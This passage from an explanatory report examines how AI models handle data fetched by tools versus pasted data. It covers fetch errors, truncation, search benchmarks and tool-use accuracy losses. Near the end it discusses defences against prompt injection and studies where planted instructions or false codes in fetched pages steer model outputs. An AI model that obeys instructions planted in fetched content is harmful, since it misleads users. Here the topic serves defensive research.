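| `content_too_large` | The PDF would take the request over a limit on pages or size | The user or developer, by removing PDFs or images already in the conversation |
| `max_uses_exceeded` | The model has used all the fetches that the developer allowed | The developer |
| `unavailable` | Anthropic's system had an internal error | Anthropic |

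An error code often doesn't identify the cause. `url_not_allowed` can result from a company rule that an administrator could quickly change, or from a robots.txt file on a site the company doesn't control. `url_not_accessible` can mean that the site was down or that the model requested a page that doesn't exist. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs the address the model requested and the settings in force at the time.

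The error codes are also easy to miss. Websites and online services report the outcome of each request with a number, and 200 means success. Anthropic puts fetch errors inside responses that are themselves marked 200, so a log that records only that number would show every request as successful, even if every fetch had failed.

Searching the responses for errors works better, but the labels change. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation labelled a failed result `web_fetch_tool_error`, and by August the label was `web_fetch_tool_result_error`. A script that searched only for the June label would miss every failure with the newer one. The list of codes also grew from eight in June to ten in November. In June there was no separate code for an address that had not appeared in the conversation, so a tester comparing runs from June and November can't just count codes.

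If the model fetches a page from inside a program that filters its content, the developer can choose to leave the call and its result out of the response. A call can also appear without a result even though nothing has gone wrong. This happens when the model calls the fetch tool and one of the developer's own tools at the same time. Anthropic waits for the developer's tool to finish before running the fetch, so the page arrives in a later response.

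Other providers' logs need the same care. In rhyannonjoy's tests of Gemini, a request completed normally even though fetching a Google Docs link failed. OpenAI warns users of its Agents API that "A completed turn does not guarantee every tool succeeded."

### Pages that arrive incomplete

A fetch can succeed but return an incomplete page. The model receives no error code, and the text comes from the right address, but the text isn't what a person would see there.

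JavaScript is a common cause of failed fetches. Many websites first send a nearly empty page and a JavaScript program that fills in the content. As of August 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool did not support such pages. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes a test on one of them, a long programming tutorial. The fetch returned only the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu, and Claude correctly identified the cause. If the sales page worked this way, the model might get the heading "First-quarter sales" and no numbers.

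A login requirement can have a similar effect. If a site sends logged-out visitors an ordinary page with a login form, the fetch tool may not report an error. The model then receives a complete and accurate copy of the login page instead of the page it requested.

A page that has lost only its end is more likely to mislead, because the remaining text can look complete. If a length limit removed the West row from the sales table, the model would see only North with 405 and South with 280, and could reasonably answer that North sold the most and that the total was 685. If the cut came one character before the end of the table, West's March figure would read 19 instead of 195. The model would still name the right region, so a tester who checked only that would miss the error in the total, which would be 1,114 instead of 1,290.

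Whether the table gets cut off depends partly on how much text comes before it. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, rhyannonjoy's copy of one page ended in the middle of a link, before the tutorial began. The format matters too. Claude estimated that one page took up about 14,000 characters as HTML but about 5,000 as Markdown, a plainer text format. The same limit could therefore keep the whole table in Markdown but cut it from the HTML version.

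Developers may not know that there is a limit. Anthropic documents truncation as an option for developers to set, but *Platform Comparisons*, by rhyannonjoy, found that the tool cut pages at roughly 20,700 characters, or about 100 kilobytes of rendered content, even when the option was unset. This figure comes from one tester and may be out of date, because Anthropic revises the tool often. The model incorrectly attributed the missing text to JavaScript. In Cursor, a programming assistant, the agent retrieved from 28 to more than 240 kilobytes of text, depending on how it fetched the page. Cursor also appears to select part of the page and present it as complete, so its agents don't report that anything is missing.

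Some rows go missing because of the model rather than the environment. If the model filters the page with its own program and that program discards the West row, this is a tool-use failure, because a better filter would have kept the row. A tester can tell whether the environment or the filter lost the row by comparing the original page with what the tool fetched, and then with what the filter passed on.

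Finally, a fetched page can be complete but old. Anthropic's tool may return a cached copy, which it saved earlier, instead of visiting the website again. Since March 2026, versions of the tool have let developers turn caching off, but it remains the default, and Anthropic recommends fresh fetches only when the user asks for them or the source changes quickly. Google's link reader also tries a stored copy first. Google says that the tool fetches a page live if it has no stored copy, but later on the same documentation page it says that the tool does not fetch live versions, so developers can't be sure how fresh a result will be.

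Suppose the company corrects West's March sales from 195 to 205, which raises the total to 1,300. A model that receives the older copy adds all nine numbers correctly and answers 1,290. The result includes a retrieval time, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether a cached copy shows when the tool first saved the page or when the model asked for it.

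## How far does performance fall when a model must find the data itself?

A model can have working tools and permission to use them and still not find what it needs. Two research teams measured how often this happens by asking models the same questions twice, first with the necessary information supplied and then with only a search tool. On both tests, accuracy fell by more than half when the models had to search. Newer models have since recovered much of the lost accuracy on one of the tests, partly because they had better search tools.

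### GPT-4.1 and a library of 100,195 documents

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Testers normally let models search the live web, but web pages change and search companies don't disclose how they rank results, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

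*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It keeps 830 of the questions, after people checked that the collection held enough evidence to answer each one. An average question has about six documents that support its answer, three of which contain the answer itself, and about 76 that turned up in searches on the same subject but don't help.

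The team tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with different amounts of help:

| What GPT-4.1 had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.86% |
| Keyword search | 14.58% |
| A better search engine | 35.42% |
| The better engine and a full-document reader | 43.61% |
| All the supporting documents, supplied directly | 93.49% |

The keyword search was BM25, a method from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The better engine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares meanings, so it can match "culinary" with a page about baking. Both returned five documents for each query and showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. With the reader, the model could open a whole document.

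GPT-4.1 answered 121 questions correctly with keyword search, 362 with the best tools and 776 with the evidence in its context window. The gap between keyword search and supplied evidence is 78.91 points (93.49 − 14.58). The better search engine closed 20.84 points (26%) of that gap and the reader closed another 8.19 (10%), leaving 49.88 (63%). These shares might have been different if the team had added the reader to keyword search first.

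GPT-4.1 missed 54 questions even with the evidence supplied. Annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer all 54, so these were reasoning failures. With the best tools, it missed 468, most of them probably for another reason.

Some failures without the reader were access failures, even though every tool worked. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document, so no query could have brought it into the context window. The reader removed this limit, but GPT-4.1 opened fewer than two documents per question on average.

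Search results also depend on the quality of the queries. When Chen, Ma and colleagues submitted each complete question as a query, the better engine's first five results included only 14.5% of the supporting documents. GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries, about nine per question, and found 37% of them. GPT-5, a stronger OpenAI model from the same year, made about 22 searches per question with the same engine and found 79%.

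### What the models already knew

GPT-5 answered 55.90% of the questions with keyword search and 70.12% with the better engine. It also answered 26.18% with no documents, which it can only have done using what it retained from training. Chen, Ma and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on BrowseComp's questions, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that a model with broad enough knowledge could answer some of them without having seen the test.

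Under either explanation, GPT-5's score of 70.12% overstates how much it found by searching. If its answers are stable from run to run, the questions it could answer with search but not from memory make up at least 70.12 − 26.18 = 43.94% of the total. The share could be as high as 70.12%, but only if GPT-5 failed with search on every question it had answered from memory, which is very unlikely. For GPT-4.1 with the same engine, the range is only 31.56% to 35.42%, so memory makes search skill much harder to measure in the stronger model.

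A model may also lose a remembered answer while searching. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but left the search tool working. Six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the stripped collection, they averaged only 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that irrelevant results drew models away from correct answers. Some models may instead have held back an answer because they found no support for it, which many users would prefer.

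The same researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them from memory, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort for the new questions as for BrowseComp's, so the new questions were probably not much harder. Models seem to search better when they already have some idea of the answer. A company's latest sales figures are closer to the new questions, because no model can have learned them in training.

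### A search engine for events that never happened

Another way to exclude memory is to invent the facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Mind-ParaWorld, a test containing 1,608 made-up future scenarios involving real subjects, such as companies, football clubs and singers.

One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gets more minutes on the pitch from the players under 21 it signs directly from the other club in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. The scenario consists of seven facts. An invented player, Ethan Graham, moves to Dortmund and plays 1,830 minutes, while another, Milos Petrovic, moves to Manchester United and plays 540. Other facts give their ages and transfer dates and confirm that there were no other such transfers, so the answer is Dortmund.

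The search engine is a language model that knows the facts of the scenario. It writes four short news results for each query, and their content depends on how the query is worded:

- If the query asks for one fact and the scenario contains it, at least one result states that fact.
- If the query asks for one fact that the scenario doesn't contain, the results give only background.
- If the query asks for several things at once or asks for a comparison, the results are vague commentary and give none of the facts.

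A single search can reveal at most one fact, so a search for Ethan Graham's minutes at Dortmund should work, but a search for which club got more minutes from young signings should not.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested models in three settings. In the supplied-data setting, the model received all the facts and had no tools. In the guided setting, it had to search, but its instructions explained how to break a question into single-fact queries. In the unaided setting, it had only the question and basic instructions for the tool. The table compares Qwen3-32B, a general model, with MindWatcher 32B, the team's own search model.

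| | Qwen3-32B | MindWatcher 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with facts supplied | 91.04% | 85.01% |
| Correct with guided search | 27.24% | 44.15% |
| Correct with unaided search | 18.35% | 38.56% |
| Fact coverage, unaided | 12.3% | 34.9% |
| Searches per question, unaided | 1.92 | 8.72 |
| Searches that found a fact, unaided | 23.8% | 43.0% |

Qwen3-32B was better than the other model at using facts but far worse at finding them. A tester who gave both models only pasted data would have ranked them in the wrong order for a job that involves searching.

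The guidance recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Qwen3-32B scored 72.69 points lower when it had to search unaided than when it was given the facts, and the guidance recovered 8.89 of those points, or 12%. It also recovered 12% of MindWatcher's loss. Longer instructions with worked examples recovered 19% for MindWatcher, but Qwen3-32B did worse with them than with the shorter version.

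### Poor queries and bad stopping

Fact coverage is the number of different facts a model finds divided by the number in the scenario. A model that found three of the seven facts about the transfers would have 43% coverage. Coverage can be low because the model stops searching too early or because its queries don't find anything, and the logs can show which.

Qwen3-32B searched too little and wrote poor queries. The hardest scenarios contain at least 11 facts, and it made an average of 1.90 searches on them. Each search can reveal only one fact, so even perfect queries would have given it a coverage of at most 1.90/11, or about 17%. Its actual coverage was 2.2%, because only about one search in eight found anything. It also searched little on BrowseComp-Plus, making about one search per question. Adding the document reader there raised its score by only 1.33 points, compared with 8.19 for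 GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 searched more in Mind-ParaWorld, averaging 8.64 searches per question, but only 12% of them found a fact. It answered 33.21% of the questions correctly. Queries didn't improve over longer runs. For MiniMax-m2.1, the share of searches that had found a fact fell from about 23% at the first search to 13% by the 28th. Some decline is natural because the easiest facts tend to come first, but the models also seem to have learned little from the queries that worked.

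Chen, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost steadily with coverage, and they treat low coverage as the main cause of failure. Difficulty explains part of the correlation, because scenarios with few facts are easier both to cover and to reason about, but it can't explain most of it. When the facts were supplied, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 94.86% on the easiest scenarios to 85.75% on the hardest, whereas in unaided search it fell from 28.87% to 9.74%.

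On BrowseComp-Plus, many models have the opposite problem and search for too long. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six models using the same harness and search engine. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. A limit of 20 searches would have kept at least 86% of each model's correct answers, assuming the models would have given the same answers when cut off. One model, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer in 38% of its runs, nearly always because search results had filled the context window.

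The difference between the tests may come from how easy it is to detect missing information. If a model can't find a publication's title, it has no answer, which makes the gap obvious. In the transfer question, a model that has found only Ethan Graham's minutes can name Dortmund and stop without finding the other player.

Since all six models in Liu and colleagues' study used the same search engine, differences in what they found must come mainly from their queries. On average, gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% of the documents containing the answer, and GLM 5.1 found 78.7%. On 366 questions, some models found at least one of these documents and others found none. The models that found at least one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that found none.

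For five of the six models, more than half of the wrong answers came from runs in which the model never found a document containing the answer. In the other runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model found at least one such document, but the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each, so the answer may never have entered the context window. These errors therefore can't all be counted as reasoning failures.

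Better search doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but a model may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, keep a checklist of the parts of the question it had not yet answered. They left the search engine and documents unchanged, so any extra evidence the model found had already been available to it.

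On 1,000 questions, the checklist cut the number of wrong answers with missing evidence from 382 to 234, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The model more often gave up or ticked off an item before it had enough evidence. Part of this shift comes from how the researchers labelled errors, because the checklist revealed premature decisions that would otherwise have counted as missing evidence. The small change in the total doesn't depend on those labels, and it suggests that a tester can't assume a model with better search will reach the score it gets when given the data.

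### The work already done in supplied documents

The gap on either test reflects both the difficulty of searching and the harder reasoning a model must do when no one has already decided which data matter.

To select documents for BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported the answer. Annotators then checked the pages and added what was missing. A model that receives these documents sees one publication that fits the clues about bread. A model that starts from the question may come across dozens of publications about food and culture and has to rule out all but one, which takes reasoning that the supplied-data condition hardly tests. It also has to write tool calls, which may itself lower performance.

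A user who pastes the sales table selects data in the same way, leaving out last year's sales, the forecasts and anything else on the page.

One way to estimate the value of selection is to supply the data without cleaning it up. OpenAI's BrowseComp Long Context test does this by giving the model a question and a long list of search results, so the model doesn't need to search. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 85.9% with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 75.5% with inputs up to twice as long. If 75.5% is a fairer ceiling than 93.49%, the gap that remained after GPT-4.1 got its best tools shrinks from 49.9 points to 31.9, and selection would explain roughly a third of the original gap. The estimate is rough because the tests may not use the same questions and the results in OpenAI's lists are still relevant ones.

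Selection helps some models much more than others. GPT-5 scored 90.0% on the shorter inputs and 88.8% on the longer ones, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 89.4% to 19.1%. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), however, includes a small test on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions in which GPT-5's accuracy fell as the researchers put more documents into its context.

A few extra documents seem to do no harm if they are relevant. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when Liu and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents and 87.4% when they gave it only those that contained the answer. Neither set included misleading documents, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

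Performance also depends on which passage the search tool shows from a document. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tested this by pausing runs in which the tool had found a useful document but shown the wrong passage, swapping in a useful passage from the same document, and letting the runs continue. In the 30 cases where the tool had left out the useful evidence completely, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and the average number of further searches fell from 10.73 to 3.87. The sample is small, and in a later batch of 11 cases the swap reduced searches but did not improve the success rate.

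Mind-ParaWorld's gap has a different weakness. Its search engine is designed to withhold the facts from broad queries, to test whether models can break a question into parts. Many real searches don't work like that. A query for a company's first-quarter sales by region could lead straight to a page with all nine figures. In Mind-ParaWorld, if each figure were a separate fact, the same query would return vague commentary, and the model would need at least nine successful searches to get them all.

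This design probably makes the unaided scores much lower than they would be with ordinary documents. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 83.40% of the Mind-ParaWorld questions with the facts supplied and only 7.40% unaided. The same model scored 52.2% in Liu and colleagues' harness on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are also designed to be very hard to search for. The comparison isn't exact because the questions differ, but a model that can hardly search would not have reached 52.2%. Mind-ParaWorld is better evidence of how models adapt to an unfamiliar search engine than of how often they would fail on the web.

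### Has the gap narrowed?

On BrowseComp-Plus, the gap between a model's score when it is given the supporting documents and its score when it must find them has narrowed a great deal. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, reported that GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions using only keyword search. They didn't test it with the documents supplied, but since no score can exceed 100%, its gap is at most 16.9 points. GPT-4.1's gap was 49.9 points with the best tools that Chen, Ma and colleagues gave it and 78.9 points with keyword search.

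Models that anyone can download have improved as well. GLM 5.1 scored 74.1% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 13.4 points below the 87.5% that GPT-4o reached with the documents supplied. GLM 5.1's own gap may be larger, since it might use the documents better than GPT-4o, an older model.

Much of the progress came from the harness. Hsu and colleagues adjusted the keyword search to suit long documents and let it keep up to 1,000 results per query, which the model could browse and open. With these changes, GPT-5 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added another 8.5 points. On this comparison, about two thirds of the total improvement came from better tools and one third from a better model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though newer than GPT-5, both scored slightly lower than it in the same harness, where each question had a time limit of five minutes.

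*CORE* (2026) reports a similar result for Tongyi DeepResearch. The model answered 4.58% of the questions without the document collection and 62.61% with a basic search tool. A tool that searched first for documents and then for details within them raised this to 70.84%, with no change to the model.

Comparisons between these studies are accurate only to within a few points, because they used different language models to grade the answers. In the BrowseComp-Plus results table published by Tevatron, a search-software project, two graders scored the same o3 answers at 63.49% and 65.9%. This difference is far too small to explain the improvement since GPT-4.1. Memory might explain more of it, because GPT-5 could answer a quarter of the questions without any documents.

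The remaining gap still depends heavily on what reaches the context window. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, 94.7% of the supporting documents appeared in GPT-5.5's stored search results, but excerpts from only 73.6% reached its context window. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had almost as many in its results (94.1%), but excerpts from only 58.2% reached its context window, and it answered 54.8% of the questions.

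Scores on the live web are also high. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, ran the original BrowseComp questions in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% with its best combination of search engine and search budget. The evidence on invented facts is older. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.41% unaided, is among the most recent models in Mind-ParaWorld's March 2026 results, so those results don't show whether newer models can handle Mind-ParaWorld's search engine.

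Company data may be harder than web pages. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi et al., 2026) tested models on databases that they could reach only through working tools. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 70.4% of the tasks when a single call to a specialised tool was enough. When it had to combine several simple operations, such as filtering and adding up, it completed about 50%. It completed 26.0% of the tasks that mixed databases with documents; some of these tasks also restricted which sources it could use. Across the models, most failures came from confusing entities or failing to match a name in a document to its counterpart in a database. Relatively few came from errors in calling tools. The study didn't test models with the data supplied, so it can't show how many of those tasks GPT-5.5 would have completed with the right rows pasted in.

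## Does a model reason worse when data reaches it through a tool?

A model that has fetched the sales table still has to add up the figures, and it may do this worse than if a user had pasted the same text. Its context window also holds descriptions of tools, rules for calling them and the calls themselves. In experiments on small and older models, adding tools lowered accuracy a lot on arithmetic but only slightly on question answering. The researchers' instructions probably caused part of the arithmetic loss. Tools can also help far more than they harm on problems that models can't solve without them.

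### Word problems with a calculator

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call the loss a "tool-use tax". They tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Their arithmetic test had 2,500 problems, based on 500 school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total, 72. The test included the original of each problem and four versions with irrelevant sentences added, such as one about Marcus selling clips to other customers last summer.

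The prompt always contained every number the model needed, so the model never had to fetch anything. The study measures what a tool does to a model's reasoning when the data is already there. It compares four conditions, each of which adds one thing to the one before:

1. *Plain reasoning.* The model works through the problem step by step without tools.
2. *Tool-style prompt.* The model still has no tools, but has to follow the strict format of a tool-using assistant.
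3. *Empty tool.* The model can call a calculator, but the calculator returns nothing useful.
4. *Working tool.* The calculator returns real results.

| Correct answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-style prompt | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Empty tool | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working tool | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

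The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the whole difference between plain reasoning and a working tool:

working tool − plain reasoning = style effect + protocol effect + computation effect

For Qwen3-32B, the three effects are:

- Style: 78.56 − 91.40 = −12.84 points
- Protocol (the routine of calling a tool and reading its reply): 50.92 − 78.56 = −27.64 points
- Computation: 75.76 − 50.92 = +24.84 points

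The effects of the prompt, the protocol and the calculator's results add up to −15.64 points. On this reading, the calculator's results added nearly 25 points, but the prompt and the protocol had already subtracted more than 40. The net loss was 14.12 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33.36 for Qwen3-4B.

The team also used 357 questions that require facts from more than one passage, again in five versions. The tools could search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. The net losses were much smaller, at 0.62 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 1.12 for Qwen3-32B and 2.47 for Qwen3-4B. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is more fragile because one bad step ruins everything after it, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from part of the evidence or from memory.

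### Where the arithmetic loss came from

An empty tool probably does harm of its own, which would make the protocol effect an unfair measure of how much tool calling hurts performance. The instructions told the models to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head", so a model that followed them and got no result had no permitted way to finish. Some of the 27.64 points may therefore come from the conflict between the instructions and the empty tool. If so, the computation effect is too large by the same amount, because a working calculator removes a problem that the empty one created.

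Leaving out the empty tool avoids this difficulty. Qwen3-32B lost only 2.80 points between the tool-style prompt and the working calculator. The other 12.84 points of its loss, or 82%, appeared before it had any tool. For the other two models, most of the loss appeared between the tool-style prompt and the working calculator: 10.16 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.76 for Qwen3-4B.

Another difference between the prompts was that the plain one asked for the reasoning before the answer, while the one for the working tool asked for the answer first and then a brief explanation. Models write from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the answer can't help produce it. The gap might be smaller if both prompts asked for the reasoning first.

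Qwen3-32B also used the calculator too little. The instructions allowed several calls, but it averaged 1.05 per problem, and in about 70% of its wrong runs it had made too few successful calculations to reach the answer. In the clips problem, this would mean calculating only 48 ÷ 2 and then answering 24. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever calculation the model sent. Qwen3-32B then scored 93.40%, slightly above its score for plain reasoning. So it could call the calculator and use the result, and its errors came mostly from the calculations it sent. These look like tool-use failures more than reasoning failures, because the calculator worked and a better request would have produced the answer. GPT-4.1-mini had a further problem, since it scored only 82.24% even when the calculator returned the correct final answer.

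Zhang, Xiong and colleagues recovered some of the loss without changing the model. They trained a small classifier that runs when the model is about to answer and can make it calculate again, and combined it with a prompt to reason in words first. On problems not used to train the classifier, the combination raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 74.88%. This closed about three quarters of the gap, compared with less than a quarter for Qwen3-32B.

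The study's results don't support its view that distracting text brings out the tax. On the original problems, Qwen3-32B scored 94.00% with plain reasoning and 77.60% with the calculator, a gap of 16.40 points. On the four versions with extra sentences, the average gap was 15.45 points. The other two models also had larger gaps on the originals, so the extra sentences hurt plain reasoning at least as much as they hurt tool use.

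A more serious limitation is that the models hardly needed a calculator. Qwen3-32B solved 669 problems with the working calculator that it failed with the empty one, but it had solved 629 of those by plain reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a redundant tool can do harm, but weak evidence about tools that a model needs.

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-condition comparison on a leading model. Related work suggests that the loss depends on the model and the task. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compares models with and without tools on mathematics and on questions that need outside knowledge, and finds gains for some model-test pairs and losses for others. On mathematics, tool calls could shorten a model's reasoning without improving its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes individual runs. In one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, used Python to check reasoning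 it had already done. In another, the small, older Qwen-2.5-7B relied on the tool and reached a wrong answer on a competition problem. A model with more training in tool use may lose less from using tools, but a few selected runs can't establish that.

### Having a tool and calling it

A tool can change a model's answer even when the model never calls it, because the tool's description is still in the context window. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the effect of calling the tool. The paper studies a crop-and-zoom tool, which lets a model enlarge part of an image. If the company had published its sales as a large scanned page, a model could use such a tool to read the small print.

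They gave the same model each question with and without the tool, and sorted the answers that changed into four groups:

- *Call gain:* wrong without the tool, right after calling it.
- *Schema gain:* wrong without the tool, right when the model had it but didn't call it. (The schema is the tool's description in the prompt.)
- *Call harm:* right without the tool, wrong after calling it.
- *Schema harm:* right without the tool, wrong when the model had it but didn't call it.

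As shares of all the questions, these give the change in accuracy:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. With the tool available, it correctly answers 14 questions it had missed, 12 by calling the tool and 2 without calling it. But it also misses 8 questions it had answered correctly, 5 after calling the tool and 3 without calling it. A tester who saw only the rise from 50 to 56 would not know about those 8 new errors.

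Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, which had no training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL, which had some. Before any further training, access to the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2% and raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%. Showing the models the tool but forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, compared with having no tool.

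The model with more training probably lost more because the ban itself did harm, as the empty calculator did. When Qwen3-VL was free to call the tool, schema harm was only about one point, although a model that calls the tool often has few chances to show such harm. Ma and colleagues reject the ban as a baseline because any comparison with it would count undoing the ban's harm as a benefit of the tool.

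They then trained both models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. By their measure, at least 70% of the change in accuracy also appeared when the models had no tool. The training made the tool less harmful but did little to help the models use it on the questions they still got wrong. The team checked 199 of Qwen2.5-VL's failures on such questions by hand. The model hadn't called the tool in 100 of them, and in 82 of those it should have. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it enlarged the wrong part of the image 52 times, and 37 times it enlarged the right part and still answered wrongly. In the other 10, the relevant detail was hard to see even after zooming. Most of the 199 were tool-use failures, while the 37 were reasoning failures.

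The published figures for the word problems don't separate runs with a tool call from runs without one, but they imply that Qwen3-32B got 215 of the 2,500 wrong by plain reasoning. With the working calculator, it solved 69 of those but missed 460 that it had solved without it. On the question-answering test, the tools corrected 61 of 1,785 answers and made 81 wrong. The net loss of 20 understates the tools' effect, because most of the 142 changes cancelled out. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway if the researchers had run the same test twice.

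### What happens when a tool returns the wrong thing

A later study helps check both accounts because it changes what the tool returns. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models with image tools on five sets of questions about fine detail. Compared with direct answering, using tools changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Ma and colleagues had also tested, was more accurate with tools on four of the five sets.

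The researchers then replaced every crop a model requested with a random piece of the same image. On the V* test, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the correct crops and 83.8% with the random ones, so the content of the crops barely affected its score. Mini-o3's score fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. It often wrote that a crop didn't match its request, and in 84.8% of runs it kept requesting crops until it reached the call limit. Forcing the models to answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss.

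Mini-o3's results on V* show how misleading the protocol effect can be. The model scored 82.3% without tools, 23.6% with a tool that returned the wrong crops, and 87.8% with a working tool. The method used for the word problems would give a protocol effect of −58.7 points and a computation effect of +64.2. Yet accuracy was 5.5 points higher with the working tool than without tools, and the large negative protocol effect arose because Mini-o3 relied on what its tool returned. Such reliance can therefore have a large effect, but a wrong crop isn't the same as an empty reply, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Qwen3-32B's 27.64 points had the same cause.

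Wang and colleagues also found that a minority of runs produced most of the benefit. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B used the crops well in 20.9% of its runs, meaning at least one crop helped and the model stopped in time. Those runs added 7.6 points to its accuracy, more than its net gain of 6.9. In another 70.7%, either it called the tool even though it was already nearly certain of its answer, or none of the crops helped. An average gain from a tool is therefore weak evidence that a model used the tool's results in any particular run.

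### The same text, pasted and fetched

Conversion or a length limit can alter a fetched page before it reaches the model, but even an exact copy may affect the model differently from pasted text. The harness labels pasted text as part of the user's message and fetched text as a tool result, and developers train models to treat the two differently, partly to defend against prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the 2025 order puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. By default, models should ignore instructions in untrusted data, which includes tool results. Releasebot's *OpenAI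 Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values.

These rules are about instructions, so they shouldn't affect the sum of nine sales figures. They could matter if the page included the line "Quote all totals in dollars". If the user pasted the page, the model could read that line as the user's own request and answer 1,290,000. If a tool fetched the page, the model should treat the line as part of the page and might answer 1,290 thousand.

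Pasted text doesn't always have the user's authority, either. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the spec's first version that also treated file attachments, text in quotation marks, and data formats such as JSON as untrusted in any message. Under that rule, the line about dollars could count as an instruction if the user pasted the page as plain text, but not if the user put it in quotation marks.

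Models don't always follow such an order. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put the same instructions in different places and recorded which one each model obeyed. In one task, five sources each gave a different rule for capitalizing the same field names, so a model could obey only one. They tested 14 models that anyone can download and collected almost 1.9 million replies. When an instruction from the user conflicted with one in a tool result, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, followed the user in 68.63% of the replies that obeyed either. For Qwen3-14B without its thinking mode, the figure was 52.57%.

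Order and message boundaries also mattered. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When each had its own message, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The test compared a user's instruction with a saved note, not a tool result, but it is probably relevant to pasting. Someone who types a request and pastes a page beneath it puts both in one message, with the request first. A fetched page arrives later in its own message, so the request loses that advantage. In some models, a stray instruction could therefore have more influence on a fetched page than on a pasted one, which is the opposite of what the rules intend. Users would seldom find out, because at most about 3% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues used mostly one-line instructions and no closed models,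 so the figures may not hold for the assistants most people use.

The little evidence available shows almost no difference between tool results and plain text for factual claims. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The model saw two records in the same message, one a tool result and the other ordinary text, and one of them contained a planted wrong code. It gave the wrong code in all 60 trials when the text contained it, and in 57 of 60 when the tool result did, declining to choose in the other three.

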